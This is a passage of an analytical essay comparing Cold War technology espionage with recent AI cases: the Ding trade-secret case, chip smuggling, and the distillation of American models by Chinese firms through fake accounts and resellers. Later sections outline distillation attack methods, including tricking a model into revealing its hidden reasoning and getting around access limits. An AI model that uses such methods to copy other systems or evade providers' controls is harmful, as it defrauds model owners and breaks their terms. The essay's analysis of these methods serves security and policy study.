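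Glitz and Meyersson, however, consider the programme a success. They estimate its benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks, against a reported yearly operating budget in the tens of millions, though they warn that the cost figures are unreliable. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Macrakis asks whether espionage could make East Germany a leader, while Glitz and Meyersson ask whether the country would have been worse off without it. Meyersson told Science that espionage is a way to keep up, not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

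### Why advanced weapons resist copying

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue more broadly in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that military technology has become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that imitation is now harder, even with globalisation and hacking. They dispute the assumption, held by many scholars of international relations, that a rising state can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. They compare Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War with China's efforts to build a stealth fighter like the American ones.

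*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), an interview, explains why stolen designs are hard to copy. Much of the knowledge behind a modern fighter is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, and is spread across thousands of people. A stolen drawing may be out of date or leave out how to make a material. Very small errors, such as impurities in a turbine blade or cooling holes of slightly the wrong width, can be fatal, and even a perfect copy of one part may corrode when it touches a neighbouring part from another maker. China had been working on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade. Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests and that its engineers did not know why.

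This is a strong argument against expecting theft to produce quick equality in jet engines, but a weaker one for the claim that theft achieves little. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's present capability to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology. That strategy combined theft with legal purchases and the use of civilian industry, so the finding doesn't show how much spies contributed, but it suggests that a patient imitator can make substantial progress.

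### A file that needs no factory

The usual reply for AI is that nobody has to reverse-engineer model weights, because a thief who knows the architecture and has enough computers can run the model. The file already contains the results of years of trial and error in training, and it can be copied exactly, without the impurities and late suppliers that can hamper copying hardware. It is as if the Soviets could have smuggled in one IBM computer and duplicated it for free, provided they had enough electricity and silicon to run the duplicates.

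Kenneth DeGraffenreid, who had studied the Farewell documents as a National Security Council official, anticipated part of this reply in 1997. He suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that countries once needed an industrial base and many engineers to develop high-tech weapons, but might now need only money. The Chinese jet engines are evidence against this. He may have been closer to the truth about software, because a country can buy or rent much of what it needs.

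Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between the value of weights and the value of methods to a thief. A thief with a leading model's weights can use the model immediately and train it further for new tasks, without doing any research of his own. A stolen method gives him no working model, but he can apply it to every model he builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards answers they prefer. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have used it to improve each of his own language models from then on.

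That makes some methods more valuable than any single model, but only to a thief who has the computing power, data and skilled staff to use them. Other thieves could still sell a method to a better-equipped buyer or use it to fix a specific weakness. Stolen methods are therefore subject to the same absorption problem as the F-18 papers, which were worth a great deal only because the people who got them already built fighters.

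Weights and methods are less separate than this suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. They also class as algorithmic secrets the techniques that make a finished model run faster and cheaper, and the software around it that improves its answers. A thief who got the weights without these might run the model more slowly than its owner and get worse answers from it. He would have to make up the difference with more chips or his own engineers, which is also a form of absorption, though much easier than learning to build a chip factory.

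### How long the advantage lasts

A stolen model also becomes outdated, because better methods keep making it cheaper to train an equally good one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that leading companies were also increasing the computing power they used for training about fivefold each year. Combined with the roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods, this multiplied their effective computing power more than tenfold annually, so a thief with a year-old model would face far stronger competition.

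How much a stolen model's age matters depends on what the thief wants to do with it. A year-old model is a poor basis for a commercial product, but it keeps all its abilities. If it could help someone write malicious software or design a weapon on the day of the theft, it still can. In 1985, Soviet weapons had been using copied Texas Instruments chips for about ten years, and the chips still worked even though American firms had moved on to better ones.

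A state could also steal repeatedly. If it obtained every new model from a leading company and had each one running three months after the company did, it would remain behind, but never by more than three months. The smallest estimate of the Soviet lag in computers was seven years. The state would be keeping up in Meyersson's sense, and the lag might be too short to matter much. The thefts would also depend on spies or hackers keeping their access through every change in the company's security, and a single informant on the state's side, like Vetrov in the KGB, could end them.

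Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A method loses its value when a better one replaces it, or when other researchers find it for themselves.

This argument is weaker if the stolen model can do AI research by itself, the theft Aschenbrenner fears most. A thief needs skilled staff to use stolen methods, and such a model could do their work. It could read the stolen code, work out the missing steps and run the experiments, so a thief without skilled staff would mainly need chips. None of the machines on the VPK's lists could do anything similar for Soviet engineers.

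Still, the owner would have the same model, and probably more chips to run it on. Faster research would also make any delay set the thief back further. If such models made research ten times faster, a thief who took three months to get his copy running would lose the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the old pace. Theft would help him catch up, but he would soon fall behind again unless he could match the owner's computing power. It would be most dangerous if the model were already capable enough to be decisive in a conflict, or if progress soon slowed for everyone, giving the thief time to catch up. Nobody can settle this from Cold War data, because no earlier stolen technology could improve itself.

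### China's capacity to absorb

China today is much better placed to use stolen technology than the Soviet Union was. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) judged that China had already pulled ahead in some areas and that its firms would probably equal or surpass Western ones in many others within about a decade. In AI, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite being trained with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Even so, no Soviet computer maker came that close to IBM.

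This closeness makes theft less necessary, because engineers of that quality will discover many methods themselves, but it also makes theft more productive. Glitz and Meyersson divided their sectors into four groups by distance from West German productivity. A given amount of stolen information had about twelve times as much effect in the closest group as in the furthest, where they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They suggest that engineers in the closer sectors were better able to use what they received.

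On balance, the East German result suggests that the Soviet record understates what China could gain, above all from stolen methods. The comparison is loose, since even the closest East German sectors belonged to a planned economy and the study concerns factories. The Soviet experience with chips applies most directly. American export controls restrict China's supply of chips, which a thief needs both to run stolen models and to train new ones. To make equivalent chips itself, China has to master the production steps that the Pentagon expected Soviet copyists to fail at, and model weights contain no information about how to do that.

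## What the known cases involving AI companies show

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved information about hardware. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents about the supercomputers that the company uses to train its models. A thief could not get this information from model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department presented the verdict as a blow against Chinese spying, but in August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts.

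### An engineer with a second job

Ding joined Google in 2019. From the spring of 2022 he pasted text and diagrams from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said this got him past Google's monitoring system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Over about a year he copied 1,255 documents totaling some 14,000 pages, according to the government's count, reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The charges rested on 105 of the documents, which described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

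During that year Ding also became chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, RongShu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system. He asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's headquarters while he was in China. Google found out in December 2023, after he gave a public talk at a Chinese technology conference.

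Most of the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from late 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme to attract skilled people, and wrote that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

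His lawyers replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports their argument that the documents were not trade secrets, since more than 160,000 employees could open many of them and Google had already published some of the contents in patents. They also compared each document to a puzzle piece, worth little without the rest, on which Google had spent billions. The prosecution's experts thought the files would let him skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. The two sides disagreed about how much use he could make of the files, as historians disagree about how much the Soviet and East German programmes absorbed from stolen technology.

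Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but acquitted him of economic espionage. Ding had finished copying the files by April 2023, and the evidence about state entities dated from September onwards. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, but prosecutors had not argued at trial that the download was itself a theft. Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Earlier in the case, Courthouse News reported, Chhabria had held that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that anyone in Beijing had sent Ding, but they failed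 to prove even that he meant to benefit China when he copied the files.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, accusing them of taking part in or supporting the theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

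Ding was more like the traders who sold embargoed machines to Moscow than the Soviet bloc's agents inside American contractors. He chose which documents to take and hoped the Chinese state would become a customer, while the agents worked for an intelligence service that wanted particular documents.

### Copying a model through its answers

Soviet engineers also learned from finished products, as when they built computers that behaved like IBM's. The closest equivalent in AI is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities, though the developer never sees the stronger model's weights.

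Developers routinely use distillation legitimately, usually to make smaller versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways to exploit a rival's model. A copier can have the rival's model write training examples, or trick it into revealing the step-by-step reasoning that many companies hide. The copier can also use it to clean errors out of their own data, or to grade their own model's attempts at hard problems, such as rewriting a large program in another language, where judging the result takes a capable model.

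In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits, according to Just Security. Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

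The White House science office responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, which found that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. The office promised to share information with the companies. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six firms and called distillation the core of those firms' strategy. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out early in 2025 and both American models came out after mid-2025. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models.

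The accused firms have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the charges an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In September, China threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Neither Tian's comments nor China's threat addressed the fake accounts.

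### How much the copiers gain

CNAS argues that competitive, technically able firms would not put so much effort into distillation unless it was worthwhile. This argument has some merit, but Soviet industry used only about a fifth of the documents its collectors brought home, so the amount taken is weak evidence of how much the taker benefited.

The volumes also look different when divided by company. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training R1, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger by orders of magnitude. A third would in fact be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the firms did not take equal shares.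 *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, another Washington think tank, attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. At the same average length, DeepSeek's share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion used for R1. On those figures, exchanges with Claude can't explain much of DeepSeek's success, though DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies.

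Properly measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It relies instead on small tests by the research group Epoch AI, in which distillation improved scores on particular benchmarks, and on remarks by Chinese researchers. One of them urged the country's firms to stop relying on shortcuts. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy goes beyond this evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

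Even a moderate gain from distillation would matter for the debate about security. CNAS argues that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and that distillation gets around this protection because the copier doesn't need the weights. Even the strictest isolated network can't prevent distillation of a model that also answers millions of customers. Distillation also saves China's scarce chips, since the American company's computers generate the data, and other Chinese developers can then learn from the first copier's model.

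This is a good reason to monitor customer accounts, but protecting weights is still worthwhile. Copying a model through customer accounts yields only an imitation of some of its abilities, which takes chips and engineers to train, whereas stealing the weights yields the model itself. Copying also works only on models that a company has opened to customers. Aschenbrenner worries most about a model that automates AI research, and a company might keep such a model internal during its most valuable months, when it could be stolen but not copied through customer accounts.

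### Brokers, smugglers and altered answers

Chip smuggling is the closest parallel to the Soviet trade diversion programme, because developers need processors in bulk. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and that Taiwanese authorities have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation. These cases concern finished chips, whereas Moscow's traders mostly wanted the machines for making them. Chinese developers can also rent computing power abroad, which leaves customs with no shipment to seize.

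Distillation also has brokers, known in the trade as transfer stations, which resell access to American models that are closed to Chinese users. CNAS found many of them running on servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. They sell through ordinary shopping sites, where the leading Claude reseller has made more than 50,000 sales. One large operator, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its regular business expenses. Like Richard Mueller, these resellers don't need to care who the customer is, and a student translating an essay may use the same account as a company copying a model.

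That mixture complicates a defence with a Cold War precedent. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make the copied data less useful. Gus Weiss's doctored chips worked on a similar principle, and he expected suspicion alone to do damage. The agencies report that Chinese firms already run quality checks to catch countermeasures, so suspicion may already be doing some of that damage. The recommendation doesn't show that companies are altering answers, however, and an altered answer sent through a transfer station might reach the student. The 1980s operation largely avoided this risk because its doctored chips went to buyers on the Soviet list.

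### Is there a Chinese VPK?

None of the AI cases shows a Chinese counterpart to the VPK, a body that orders particular items and tracks what happens to them. Ding cited Beijing's AI policies to investors, but a published policy is much less specific than an order for a named document. According to the prosecution, he uploaded more Google files when potential investors asked for technical details, so in practice his requirements came from them.

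The agencies write that the six distilling firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the government directed them. CNAS goes a little further and suggests possible coordination, because the three firms that Anthropic named in February used similar methods. Shared suppliers could explain the similarity just as well, since many transfer stations run on the same two free software packages. MiniMax's behaviour also looks commercial. It redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the release, whereas a Soviet ministry had to send its request through the VPK.

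This record fits a pattern of firms and individuals pursuing profit, with the state encouraging or tolerating them, better than it fits a central programme. The state can still benefit. CNAS reports that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and others, and that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system that uses DeepSeek. This arrangement may be more efficient than the Soviet one, because the engineers who take the material also use it, and a firm that copies useless data loses its own money.

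Still, the evidence comes from court files and from companies monitoring their own customers. Neither source would easily reveal any planning body in Beijing like the Soviet VPK, which was exposed only by the papers Vetrov leaked.

### No stolen weights in these cases

No state stole a frontier model's weights in any of these cases. Ding took infrastructure documents, the distillers collected models' answers, and the smugglers moved chips.

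Thefts of model weights may be rare. Weights are among AI companies' most closely guarded assets, and distillation costs less and carries less risk. A Chinese developer that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to distill the model through thousands of fake accounts. But an intelligence service might not share stolen weights with commercial firms, because a public product built on them could reveal the theft. The fake accounts are therefore stronger evidence that the firms lack the weights than that the state does.

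Thefts may also be happening without anyone outside hearing of them. RAND's national security experts said this of most well-resourced state attacks, and it was true of much Soviet collection before 1981. Ding's case gives this reading some support. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet he copied documents for about a year, and Google caught him only after he advertised his plans at a conference, which a trained agent would not have done. But he was copying text that many thousands of colleagues could read, and a company should have a better chance of noticing someone who moves terabytes of weights. The cases can't show how often weights leak, but they suggest that companies would be slow to notice the loss of methods.

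### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that key methods would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Ding's case does not support this forecast, because he finished copying files in April 2023, more than a year before it was made, and the trial produced no evidence that he had passed them to anyone. Distillation is also weak evidence for the forecast, since it copies what a model can do and reveals only part of how the company built the model.

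Chinese models have come closer to American ones. On an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP puts the American lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 in January 2025. That low point came only seven months after the forecast, and by November 2025 the lead had grown to about 9. In a later comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

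Stolen methods could have helped to produce those numbers, but so could good Chinese engineering, published research, smuggled chips or distillation. SCSP itself warns that convergence does not establish causation. For example, the American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which would help explain the small gap without any leak of methods. The widening of the gap during 2025 doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast either, since American companies may have sped up. To confirm his forecast, someone would have to trace an unpublished method from an American company to a Chinese one, through a court case, a defector or a set of files like Vetrov's.
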